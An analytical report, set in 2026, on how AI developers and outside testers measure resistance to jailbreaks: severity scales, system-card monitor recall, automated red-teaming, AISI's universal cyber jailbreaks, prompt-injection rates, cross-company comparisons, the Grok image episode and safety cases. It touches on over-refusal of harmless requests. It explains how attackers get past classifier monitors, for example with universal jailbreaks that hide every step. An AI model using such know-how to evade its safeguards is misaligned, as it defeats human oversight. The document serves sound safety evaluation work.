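The type of jailbreak matters because almost every safeguard can be jailbroken somehow. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. One jailbreak disproves a claim of perfect security, but Anthropic had claimed only that its safeguards were extremely difficult to break.

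Bayes' rule shows how much a jailbreak should change someone's opinion of a safeguard:

odds of inadequacy afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the finding if inadequate ÷ chance of the finding if adequate)

Suppose a regulator thinks a safeguard is equally likely to be adequate or inadequate. If testers find a minor jailbreak within a week in 95% of adequate safeguards and 100% of inadequate ones, finding one that quickly raises the probability that the safeguard is inadequate from 50% to only 51%. If they find a universal jailbreak within a week in 5% of adequate safeguards and 50% of inadequate ones, finding one that quickly raises the probability from 50% to 91%. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

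### The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Shortly after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), for grading jailbreaks that help with hacking. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

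A reviewer scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | Greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Takes skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

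If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the reviewer adds the four scores to get an initial level, which the reviewer can then raise but not lower. Reasons to raise it include a single very dangerous output, the lack of a quick fix, and other known weaknesses that combine with the jailbreak to make both worse.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical vulnerability that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and used it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak would have received a serious rating. If someone did the same today, the gain would be zero because every security scanner already detects the vulnerability. The jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 even if it were public and worked on the first try.

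By the same reasoning, Amazon's finding would be rated CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in the report. That rating would be too low if the technique also worked on harder vulnerabilities that nobody had tested it on.

Comparing a jailbreak with other available tools can also hide a shared problem. Suppose two companies release equally capable models that can find vulnerabilities no other tool can, and attackers can jailbreak both. A jailbreak of either model adds nothing that attackers can't already get from the other. Both jailbreaks could therefore be rated CJS-0, even though fixing both would take a dangerous ability away from attackers.

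### What the scale leaves to judgement

The scale is more informative than a pass-or-fail verdict, under which a harmless answer and a complete cyberattack are both failures. It also makes it easier to see what people disagree about. For example, Anthropic and its critics could agree that Amazon's technique was easy to use and argue only about its capability gain.

Adding the scores makes sense if each axis is roughly logarithmic, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities they represent, and expected harm is also a product. But the reviewer still has to assume that one point is worth the same on every axis. Take two invented jailbreaks:

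| | Jailbreak A | Jailbreak B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 1 |
| Breadth | 0 | 1 |
| Ease of weaponization | 1 | 2 |
| Discoverability | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 5 |

Jailbreak A gives expert-level help with one vulnerability, and few people know about it. Jailbreak B gives slight help with several tasks and is easier to find and use. They receive the same initial level, but A would be much worse if its one vulnerability were in software that controls power stations. A reviewer could then raise A's level, but reviewers might disagree about whether to do so.

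The reviewer's most consequential judgement is whether to count a small capability gain as zero. A public, easy and broad jailbreak is CJS-0 if the reviewer gives it no points for capability gain, but could be rated much higher with one point. This was also the main technical question in the dispute over Fable 5.

CNAS proposes four axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Three of them largely overlap with Anthropic's, but depth has no direct equivalent. It measures whether a jailbreak works for one answer, a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out by itself. This distinction is useful for describing AISI's jailbreak, which worked for single questions within hours but did not reliably work for long attacks.

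Resilient Cyber criticises Anthropic's scale for leaving out where a model is used. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous if the model controls a company's servers than if it answers customers' questions. The article compares the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Organisations long used CVSS scores to decide which flaws to fix first, although the basic score doesn't reflect whether attackers are exploiting a flaw or how important the affected system is. The US government has since replaced its CVSS-based rules for fixing flaws with a broader decision process.

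### Who should grade the failures?

Anthropic began using the four axes in its safety reports within about two months. In its September report on Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Claude Opus 5. This is a weaker claim than its June statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Anthropic's example of a critical jailbreak is universal, easy to find and easy to use on a highly capable model, so a universal jailbreak that only a few experts could find might not qualify as critical.

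Anthropic had also changed what its safeguards were supposed to block. Fable 5.1 lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities, so much of what Amazon reported in June would no longer count as a failure. The change may well be right, since Moussouris and others had argued that defenders need this ability. But it also means the number of reported jailbreaks could fall without the model becoming harder to misuse.

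A developer that judges whether its own safeguards failed has an interest in finding few failures. The security company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that the model had given only help that its policy allows. In four of the cases, the testers produced a working exploit by also using a less capable model. Anthropic expects that less capable models would do about as well without Fable 5.1. This may be correct, but checking it requires testing the less capable model alone on the same tasks and publishing the results.

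Resilient Cyber compares this arrangement to software vendors scoring their own vulnerabilities. It would prefer an independent body to run the scale, such as OWASP, a non-profit that already has a draft scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The article's author and a representative of Anthropic are both founding members of that project.

CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce reported jailbreaks, test them on models from several companies and assess their severity. This would remove the developer's conflict of interest, but the government may have one too. Earlier in 2026, the administration had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over military use of its models. Sacks denied that this dispute was connected to the export controls, but Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that the administration's hostility to Anthropic raised serious questions about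 the administration's motives.

Outsiders could check a government's grades more easily if it published its evidence. But shortly before Fable 5's release, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models, according to the Center for AI Safety. AISI has also had less access to Anthropic's newest models. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before the September release.

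## What do AI developers report about robustness, and can the reports be compared?

Most public information about how well safeguards resist attack comes from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. A single card can contain results that seem to contradict each other. The GPT-5.6 system card of July 2026 reports that OpenAI's monitor caught most harmful test cases and that OpenAI's best automated attack stopped working after fixes. It also reports that the UK's AISI broke the cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing.

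### Three results for GPT-5.6

The monitor is the two-tier system of classifiers that checks conversations outside the model. OpenAI tested it on difficult examples: borderline or high-risk cases from real traffic, conversations that its investigators wanted the monitor to catch, and synthetic cases of misuse that had not appeared in real traffic. The monitor's recall was:

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
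|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Answers | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

The monitor missed about one in 20 biology examples and nearly one in five cybersecurity examples. If "overall" means that the monitor caught either the prompt or the answer, the second check added very little in cybersecurity. If the two checks failed independently, both would miss about 5% of examples (25.1% × 20.2%). The monitor missed 19.4%, so it probably failed on the prompt and the answer in many of the same conversations. OpenAI doesn't give a false-positive rate with these figures, so readers can't tell how much harmless work the monitor also blocked.

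For the second result, OpenAI spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip, searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. That is about a month of work for 1,000 chips. It then tried the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of steps:

| Setting | CyberGym tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, with blocking switched off | 83.0% |
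| Jailbreak, with the original safeguards | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, after further fixes | 0% |

The first two rows show that the jailbreak hardly reduced the model's abilities. The original blocking prevented most of the harm but still let the attacker solve one task in ten. The final 0% applies only to this one jailbreak, which OpenAI already knew about when it made the fixes.

The third result comes from AISI, which tested the safeguards in several rounds while OpenAI fixed the problems AISI found. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, and they appeared to preserve the model's abilities. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

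### Why the three results are compatible

The monitor's recall was measured on a fixed set of examples, whereas AISI's testers could keep changing their approach until something worked. A monitor that catches 80.6% of the examples in a test set can still miss nearly everything from an attacker who has learned what it fails to detect.

Suppose an attack takes ten harmful steps and the monitor has an independent 80.6% chance of catching each one. The attacker would get all ten past the monitor about once in 13 million tries. But with a universal jailbreak the chances are not independent, because whatever hides the first step from the monitor may hide the other nine as well. OpenAI says this is why it worries most about universal jailbreaks, which spare the attacker the rapidly growing effort of finding a new jailbreak for every step.

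The automated result is compatible with AISI's because fixing one jailbreak leaves others working. AISI's success suggests that even a very large automated search is a poor substitute for skilled people, at least with the search methods OpenAI used for this model.

Of the three results, the recall figures are the best for estimating how the monitor handles people who make no special effort to avoid it, although the monitor may catch more of their requests than it did in this deliberately difficult test. The figures do not show that four out of five cyberattackers would fail. AISI's result is the best evidence about expert attackers, but it does not show that the safeguards are useless. Nor does the final 0% show that nobody could get past them.

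Unlike a criminal, AISI could also read the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the monitor's reasoning, and see immediately how the classifiers labelled each attempt. An outsider would probably need longer than a few hours, but nobody has measured how much longer. OpenAI also doesn't report how quickly it would have banned an ordinary account that behaved as AISI's testers did. The finding concerns cybersecurity, so it isn't evidence that the biology safeguards were equally weak.

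Four private companies with similar inside information also attacked GPT-5.6, starting on June 3. OpenAI reports that it mitigated all of their findings before launch but doesn't give their number or severity, so the findings could have been two minor problems or 50 serious ones.

### The worst case and the tenfold increase

OpenAI reports a "worst-case defender success rate" for GPT-5.6. To measure it, OpenAI takes attack strategies from its own red-teaming exercises and uses them in conversations that adapt to the model's answers. The model succeeds only if it avoids giving harmful help in every attempt that the budget allows. "Worst-case" therefore means the worst of the attempts that OpenAI made, and a different attacker might do better. OpenAI also runs this test on the model without its classifiers.

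The score is less reliable at large budgets because the grader has more chances to make a mistake, and OpenAI calls the results "directional rather than definitive". GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5, even though OpenAI described the new model's safeguards as its most robust yet. The result doesn't contradict that description, because OpenAI had mainly strengthened the outer layers, which this test leaves out.

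OpenAI also states that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on previous models. This describes the amount of activity blocked, so it doesn't mean that attackers succeed a tenth as often.

Catching more of the same activity could explain the whole increase only if the earlier safeguards caught 10% of that activity or less. That seems unlikely, since OpenAI found that its reasoning monitor performed about as well as GPT-5.5's in offline tests. More likely, the new safeguards cover a wider range of requests, including many that are only possibly harmful. OpenAI calls its approach "more conservative" and lets blocked users retry their requests on a less capable model.

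Suppose the old safeguards blocked 200 conversations a day, of which 150 were malicious, and the new ones block 2,000, of which 180 are malicious. Blocking has risen tenfold, but the safeguards stop only 30 more malicious conversations a day. To judge the improvement, readers would need to know what share of blocked conversations are malicious and have an estimate of how many malicious conversations still get through.

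### From 59% to 91.5%

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and classified it as the company's first model with "Critical" cybersecurity capability, the highest level in its risk framework. Two days before the release, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI had AI attackers write the prompts to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so it expected those models to do badly. It disclosed this in the system card but not in the announcement. Selecting prompts this way can create a large gap in refusal rates even between equally strong models. Suppose two models each fail on a random 10% of attacks, and a tester keeps only the attacks that beat the older one. The older model will refuse none of them, and the newer one will refuse 90%.

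The effect of prompt selection is even clearer in biology. The Astra card includes two tests of severe biology requests, both on the model without its outer safeguards:

| Prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out synthetic, red-teaming and production prompts | 94.3% safe | 99.8% safe |
| Prompts designed to jailbreak earlier models | 10.3% refused | 98.2% refused |

The first row alone suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol was already quite safe and that Astra was slightly better, but the second row makes GPT-5.6 Sol look almost defenceless. Both rows accurately describe how the models handled the prompts in each test, but neither estimates how often the models would give harmful help in real use.

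Astra's improvement is still likely to be real. OpenAI trained it to resist automated attackers, but half of the prompts in each jailbreak set came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training. Astra must have refused at least 83% of those prompts to reach 91.5% in cybersecurity, even if it refused all the others. It also beat earlier models in conversations with adaptive attackers that OpenAI had kept out of training.

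The size of the improvement is much less certain. OpenAI explains in *Path to Astra* that it concentrated on system-level safeguards for GPT-5.6 and put more work into the model itself for Astra. Comparing the models alone therefore leaves out much of GPT-5.6's protection, and the gap between the two complete products could be considerably smaller.

Outside tests with the safeguards switched on also found an improvement. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, used a benchmark called BioTIER, which contains both requests that a model should refuse and harmless ones. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of the harmless requests, up from 1%.

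Tests of hidden instructions, or prompt injection, also suggest that the gain depends on who supplies the attacks. With OpenAI's own automated attacker, GPT-Red, the share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the success rate fell 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. The security company Gray Swan tested the models on 1,810 attacks it had collected earlier in 2026. The estimated rate of success within 15 attempts fell roughly threefold, from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra.

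The difference in the number of attempts explains little of this. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, Gray Swan's results would correspond to 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, which is still only about a 3.5-fold reduction. A more likely reason is that Astra was trained against GPT-Red, which would help it do especially well in OpenAI's own test. The Gray Swan figure may better indicate how Astra would handle attacks from other people, although it too comes from a fixed set.

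### The model or the whole system?

A test of the complete product can hide the failure of one layer. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions of the model, which OpenAI supplied with different safeguards. With full production safeguards, every version refused all of SecureBio's requests about evading biosecurity screening. But when OpenAI switched off the outer classifiers, an early version rarely refused.

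SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers. A test of the complete system would have produced the same perfect score before and after this fix.

The fix still matters, because the model's refusals protect users when the classifiers fail. Suppose the classifiers miss 1% of harmful requests. If the model refuses 98% of the requests they miss, two in 10,000 harmful requests get through. If it refuses only 5%, 95 in 10,000 get through, nearly 50 times as many. A test with a few hundred harmful requests would probably find at least one failure at the higher rate but could easily find none at the lower.

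SecureBio found the problem in one early version on one benchmark, so it isn't evidence that the released model was weak. However, newer models are not necessarily more robust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays a more general admission from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that OpenAI adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after seeing their resistance to jailbreaks get worse.

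A model may also have different safeguards for different customers. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme gives approved security professionals looser restrictions. GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write demonstration exploits under its standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue. A robustness figure for ordinary accounts is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker could do with a stolen professional account, a risk that OpenAI includes in its threat model.

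Some outside tests measure what models can do without safeguards. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) measured how well these models and GPT-5.6 Sol could break into a simulated company network with their cyber safeguards disabled. The results help estimate the harm a complete jailbreak could cause, but they don't show how hard it would be to find one. In the Astra card's section on jailbreak testing, OpenAI doesn't report an AISI test like the one that had repeatedly broken GPT-5.6's safeguards, so readers can't tell from the card whether AISI would have found Astra harder to break.

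### Why trends break between cards

Scores for the same model can change from one card to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on October 7, covers updated versions of two smaller GPT-6 models. According to 鲍, in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report about that card, it compares GPT-6 Sol with a GPT-5.6 Sol whose scores are higher than they were in September:

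| Test of biology refusals | GPT-5.6 Sol, September card | GPT-5.6 Sol, October card | GPT-6 Astra, September card | GPT-6 Sol, October card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 0.943 | 0.954 | 0.998 | 0.980 |
| Dual-use | 0.911 | 0.945 | 0.970 | 0.971 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate on dual-use requests fell from 8.9% to 5.5% between the two cards. OpenAI may have tested a newer version of the model or changed the test. It warns that it still updates its older models and that its policies, graders and datasets change over time.

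Comparing a September score with an October one is therefore misleading. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol scored almost the same on dual-use requests, at 0.970 and 0.971, but Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by 5.9 percentage points in its card, while GPT-6 Sol led it by only 2.6. If the test became easier, Astra might score well above GPT-6 Sol on the October version.

Developers sometimes have good reasons to change or abandon a test. OpenAI replaced its "Connectors" prompt injection test with GPT-Red because scores had risen from 0.649 for GPT-5.1 to 1.000 for GPT-5.5. In the GPT-5.6 card, it also merged its "hate" and "harassment" categories because they overlapped. Both changes leave readers without a continuous series of results.

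OpenAI partly solves this by running older models on each new test. Comparisons within one card are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between cards. But comparisons within a card can still favour the newest model if OpenAI builds the new test from cases that its older models failed.

Even the amount of effort spent on testing is hard to compare. OpenAI reported over 700,000 chip-hours of automated red-teaming for GPT-5.6 and about 200,000 for GPT-6 Astra. The Astra figure, however, covers only one part of the work on that model, and it includes the computing power used by the model under attack but not by the attackers. OpenAI also believes its newer attackers find more weaknesses with the same amount of computation.

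The standard for a successful jailbreak may also have changed. In the GPT-5.6 tests, private red-teamers could report a universal jailbreak if it produced prohibited answers to several requests, and OpenAI then checked it on longer tasks. For Astra, OpenAI counted only jailbreaks that gave access to prohibited behaviour and preserved enough of the model's ability to do the work. Four private companies found none that met these criteria, though they may have found others that didn't. OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and OpenAI then worked to fix them.

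### Comparing companies

Comparisons between companies have all of these problems, and the companies also choose different measures. The table lists some of the results from OpenAI's recent reports, along with Anthropic's test of its 2026 production classifiers:

| Result | What is counted | Attacker budget | What was tested | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6: 80.6% recall in cybersecurity | Difficult harmful examples | None, fixed examples | Monitor | OpenAI |
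| GPT-5.6: 0% success after fixes | CyberGym tasks | One known jailbreak, from a search of over 700,000 chip-hours | Whole system | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6: universal cyber jailbreaks in every round | Rounds of testing | Often hours, with inside information | Whole system | AISI |
| GPT-6 Astra: 91.5% refused in cybersecurity | Adversarial prompts | Fixed prompts, written in advance | Model alone | OpenAI |
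| GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% prompt injection success | Attack scenarios | 15 attempts each | Model with safeguards | Gray Swan |
| GPT-6 Astra: 82.9% refused in biology | Requests that should be refused | No search for jailbreaks | Model with safeguards | SecureBio |
| Anthropic's classifiers: one high-risk vulnerability | 198,000 attempts | About 1,736 hours | Model with classifiers | Bug bounty participants |

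No two rows measure the same thing. Anthropic's single vulnerability in 198,000 attempts can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 8.5%. A bug bounty participant may make thousands of failed attempts while developing one attack. For OpenAI's figure, Gray Swan started with attacks it had already selected and counted a scenario as a failure if any of 15 attempts worked. The two tests also involved different kinds of harm.

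Anthropic's later reports grade jailbreaks by severity, so they are no easier to compare with OpenAI's. A refusal rate of 91.5% can't be converted into a severity level, because any failure in the remaining 8.5% could be harmless or extremely dangerous.

Outside organisations can avoid some of these differences by running the same test on different developers' models. FAR.AI's leaderboard does this, and its random search found universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro but not for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But AISI found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, which suggests that a low-effort, non-adaptive search is better at distinguishing between weakly protected models than between strongly protected ones.

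### The 2025 cross-evaluation

OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more direct comparison in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside four of its own models, including o3 and o4-mini, which reason step by step before answering. Anthropic published its results for OpenAI's models separately. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards to keep them from interfering with the tests, so the results describe the models rather than the products people used.

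For jailbreaks, OpenAI combined 60 prohibited questions with about 20 attack variations each. An automated grader scored how harmful each answer was. OpenAI then reported a measure called Goodness@0.1:

Goodness@0.1 = average of (1 − harmfulness score) over the most harmful tenth of attempts

This measure uses the worst tenth of answers, so serious failures count for much more than they would in an ordinary average, which can hide a few of them among hundreds of refusals. The single worst answer, which may be a fluke, does not determine the result.

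However, Goodness@0.1 also gives more weight to the grader's mistakes than the average does. Suppose a model gives 1,200 answers, of which 24 are completely harmful and the rest harmless. The average goodness is 0.98. The most harmful tenth is 120 answers, so Goodness@0.1 is 1 − 24/120, or 0.80. Now suppose the grader wrongly marks another 24 answers as completely harmful. The average falls only to 0.96, but Goodness@0.1 falls to 0.60, because all 24 mistakes fall in the worst tenth.

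Something similar happened in the real test. The two Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but after reading many of the apparent failures, OpenAI concluded that grader errors caused most of the difference. The grader tended to recognise blunt refusals but misjudge answers that steered the user towards something harmless. The Claude models gave more of these answers, so the grader was less accurate for them than for OpenAI's models. Even after OpenAI allowed for these errors, its older models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were clearly weaker.

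OpenAI's admission is credible because the mistakes favoured its own models. The mistakes also show why people need to read the answers in a cross-evaluation, especially when two models have similar scores.

Another of OpenAI's tests was biased in the opposite direction. It measured whether users could persuade a model to break an app developer's instructions. Human testers had developed the conversations to exploit weaknesses in particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI replayed the same messages to Claude. The Claude models did better than o3, but they might have done worse against testers who had spent the same time looking for Claude's weaknesses. OpenAI warned that the comparison was not strictly like-for-like.

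A high score can also result from a model's limited abilities. Some jailbreaks seemed to fail on the Claude models only because the models did not understand the request. This protection could disappear as a model becomes more capable, so it is weak evidence that the next version will be equally safe.

Both companies have since replaced the models covered by the exercise, but its design is still useful. A modern version could give the same outside testers equal time and equal access to each company's complete system, let them adapt their attacks to each one, and have people check every reported success. The testers would also need to measure how often each system refused harmless requests. OpenAI suspects that GPT-6 Luna owes some of its high robustness scores to a general tendency to refuse.

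In September 2026, OpenAI announced it was working with industry partners on a common system for rating jailbreaks. It did not say whether this was the severity scale that Anthropic was drafting with other companies. A shared scale would make it easier to compare the jailbreaks that testers find in different models. The number of jailbreaks found would still be comparable only if the testers had similar skill, time and access, because a company that allows only a brief test will usually have fewer to report.

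## Which measure should decide whether a safeguard is adequate?

Even if every developer ran the same tests, someone would still have to decide what result is good enough. Commentators disagree about this, partly because they have different harms in mind, and a measure that works well for insults may be useless for biological weapons.

### Frequent harms of limited severity

In a commentary on GPT-5.6, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that it didn't matter much if people could jailbreak the model into hateful statements, "so long as hateful outputs are rare in practice". He preferred OpenAI's forecast for ordinary traffic to its tests on difficult prompts. For biological and cyber misuse, he instead asked whether layers of safeguards could stop an attacker from completing the long chain of steps that severe harm requires.

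The best argument for prevalence here is that a jailbreak for hateful text adds very little harm, because someone who spends an hour extracting a hateful paragraph could have written it in a minute. A developer can do more good by reducing the much larger number of hateful answers that people get without trying to, and prevalence will fall as the developer succeeds.

The prevalence of chatbot answers doesn't reflect how many people eventually read them. A propagandist might jailbreak a model once and post the result to a million people, and it would still count as one answer.

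Prevalence also measures violations of a company's policy, which may not be harmful, so a falling rate is an improvement only if the policy prohibits the right things. Mowshowitz thought the forecast rise in sexual content from GPT-5.6 was probably an improvement. He also argued that the best rate of mental health violations is above zero, because a model that never breaks the rules may be too cautious to help someone in danger.

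### Rare and catastrophic harms

Worst-case tests can find a weakness in a chatbot's safeguards before anyone exploits it to build a biological weapon, while traffic data would reveal the misuse too late. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that whether people can misuse an AI system for such a weapon depends on its developers' safeguards "and how they test them". Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, and Anthropic relied heavily on attack tests when it released its first model under ASL-3 safeguards.

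The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that red-teaming can settle whether a model is safe. In their early 2024 AI Snake Oil essay *AI safety is not a model property*, they write that to the question of whether people can misuse a model, "the answer is always yes". They would use red-teaming as an early warning instead. If testers find that a model can automate a whole cyberattack, for example, defenders can start preparing for such attacks.

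This objection is strong against pass-or-fail tests, since AISI eventually broke every system it had tested by the end of 2025, but weaker against tests that measure how many hours an attack takes. A developer that learns its safeguards can withstand 50 hours of expert work still has to estimate how many real attackers would put in that much effort.

### Can safety be judged from the model alone?

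Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that a model usually has too little information about the situation to tell good uses from bad ones. A phishing email may look just like an ordinary message about a work deadline. The malicious part is the linked web page, which is never part of the model's input. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails.

Neither prevalence nor attack success rate would capture this kind of misuse, because a judge who reads only the email has no reason to mark it as harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences placed outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of malicious websites.

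They predicted a similar problem in biology. Most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would be about general biology, so a model guaranteed never to help would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. Anthropic came close to this with Claude Fable 5, although its August update showed that a better classifier can avoid refusing many students and patients.

Another part of their argument is less convincing now. They pointed out that information about pathogens was already on the internet and that the hard part was the laboratory work, but models have improved a great deal since then. According to Mowshowitz, SecureBio concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol without its safeguards would substantially help key experts, although it would not replace all the practical skills they need.

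A reply, *ai safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept some exceptions. For example, AI-generated child sexual abuse material is harmful however it is used, so they want models to refuse to produce it.

They also think misuse is much easier to catch afterwards than to prevent in the model, because an investigator can examine hundreds of queries from one account. In 2024 they complained that developers had published too little to show how well catching it afterwards worked.

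Anthropic has since published some evidence in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a method in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation right after it responds. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Since June, Anthropic has also used it to find large-scale misuse that its other methods had missed.

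The 78% may overstate recall, because it leaves out harmful conversations that the stronger classifier also missed. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, only about 7% of the flags would be correct. That precision is good enough for choosing which conversations to investigate, but not for banning accounts automatically.

### Grok's sexualised images

In early 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok caused a great deal of harm, and users needed almost no skill to make it do so. Users could ask Grok's account on the social network X to alter photos of real people. According to a news report carried by LexisNexis, simple text requests were enough to undress someone in a photo. Grok then posted the result publicly.

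On December 31, 2025, Elon Musk, who owns xAI, shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and requests then surged. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine.

Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexualised:

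- The New York Times used one AI model to find images of women among 525,000 posts, and another to identify the sexual ones. Reporters checked a selection by hand. The newspaper concluded that at least 41% of Grok's 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.
- The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 images and analysed them with the help of AI. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the results. CCDH counted 12,995 of the images as sexualised, or 65%, and scaled this up to about 3 million of the 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days.
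- The non-profit AI Forensics collected 20,000 images from December 25 to January 1. Bouchaud, in *Grok Unleashed*, reports that 53% showed people in minimal clothing, and that 81% of those people appeared to be women.

The results are fairly consistent. AI Forensics' figures imply that about 43% of images showed women in minimal clothing, close to the Times's 41%. CCDH's figure is higher partly because it also includes men and children.

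CCDH's sample was large enough that chance would shift its total by only about 30,000 images either way. CCDH's definition of "sexualised" affects the total much more. It counted images of people in underwear or swimwear, and Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that CCDH did not assess whether those people had consented. The 3 million images therefore include some that nobody objected to.

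The number of sexualised images of children is less certain. CCDH found 101 in its sample and estimated a total of about 23,000. With so few examples, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. AI Forensics found that 2% of its images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, four times CCDH's share, but it used a different age limit and covered different days.

A worst-case test would have failed Grok's safeguards, but it would also fail a safeguard that only an expert could break. Prevalence shows that Grok's failures were routine, but not how many there were. If 41% of images had been sexualised both before and after the surge, prevalence would have stayed the same while the number of sexualised images rose fourteenfold.

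On January 8, X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users. The following week it said the account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. All three estimates used public posts, so repeating them could show a large improvement even if users had simply moved to the app.

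Outsiders may struggle to measure even the public posts. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch into the wider problem of AI-generated sexual images on the platform.

The episode is also relevant to the argument about context. Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed sexual images made without consent as an exception to their rule, but withdrew the example because a model can't determine whether the person in a photo has consented. They still thought refusing all nude images was a reasonable trade-off, since it inconveniences legitimate users far less than refusing to write emails would. X made a similar trade-off in its new rule, which banned revealing images of real people whether or not they had consented.

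### What is a safety case?

One way to combine all this evidence is a safety case, a structured argument that the risk from a system is acceptable. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) quotes the British defence ministry's definition, which requires evidence that "a system is safe for a given application in a given environment".

This definition partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor, because it includes the context. McDermid, Jia and Habli point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) that safety engineers traditionally assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. Work on advanced AI models more often considers dangers, such as help with making bombs, without tying them to a specific application.

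The simplest safety case for an AI model is that it can't do anything dangerous enough to matter. Once a model has dangerous abilities, the developer has to argue that its safeguards keep the risk low. Clymer and colleagues wrote a detailed example of such an argument for an imaginary AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. In their example, a novice has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and the developer has to show that the expected harm the assistant adds stays below a fixed threshold.

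### From attacker effort to remaining harm

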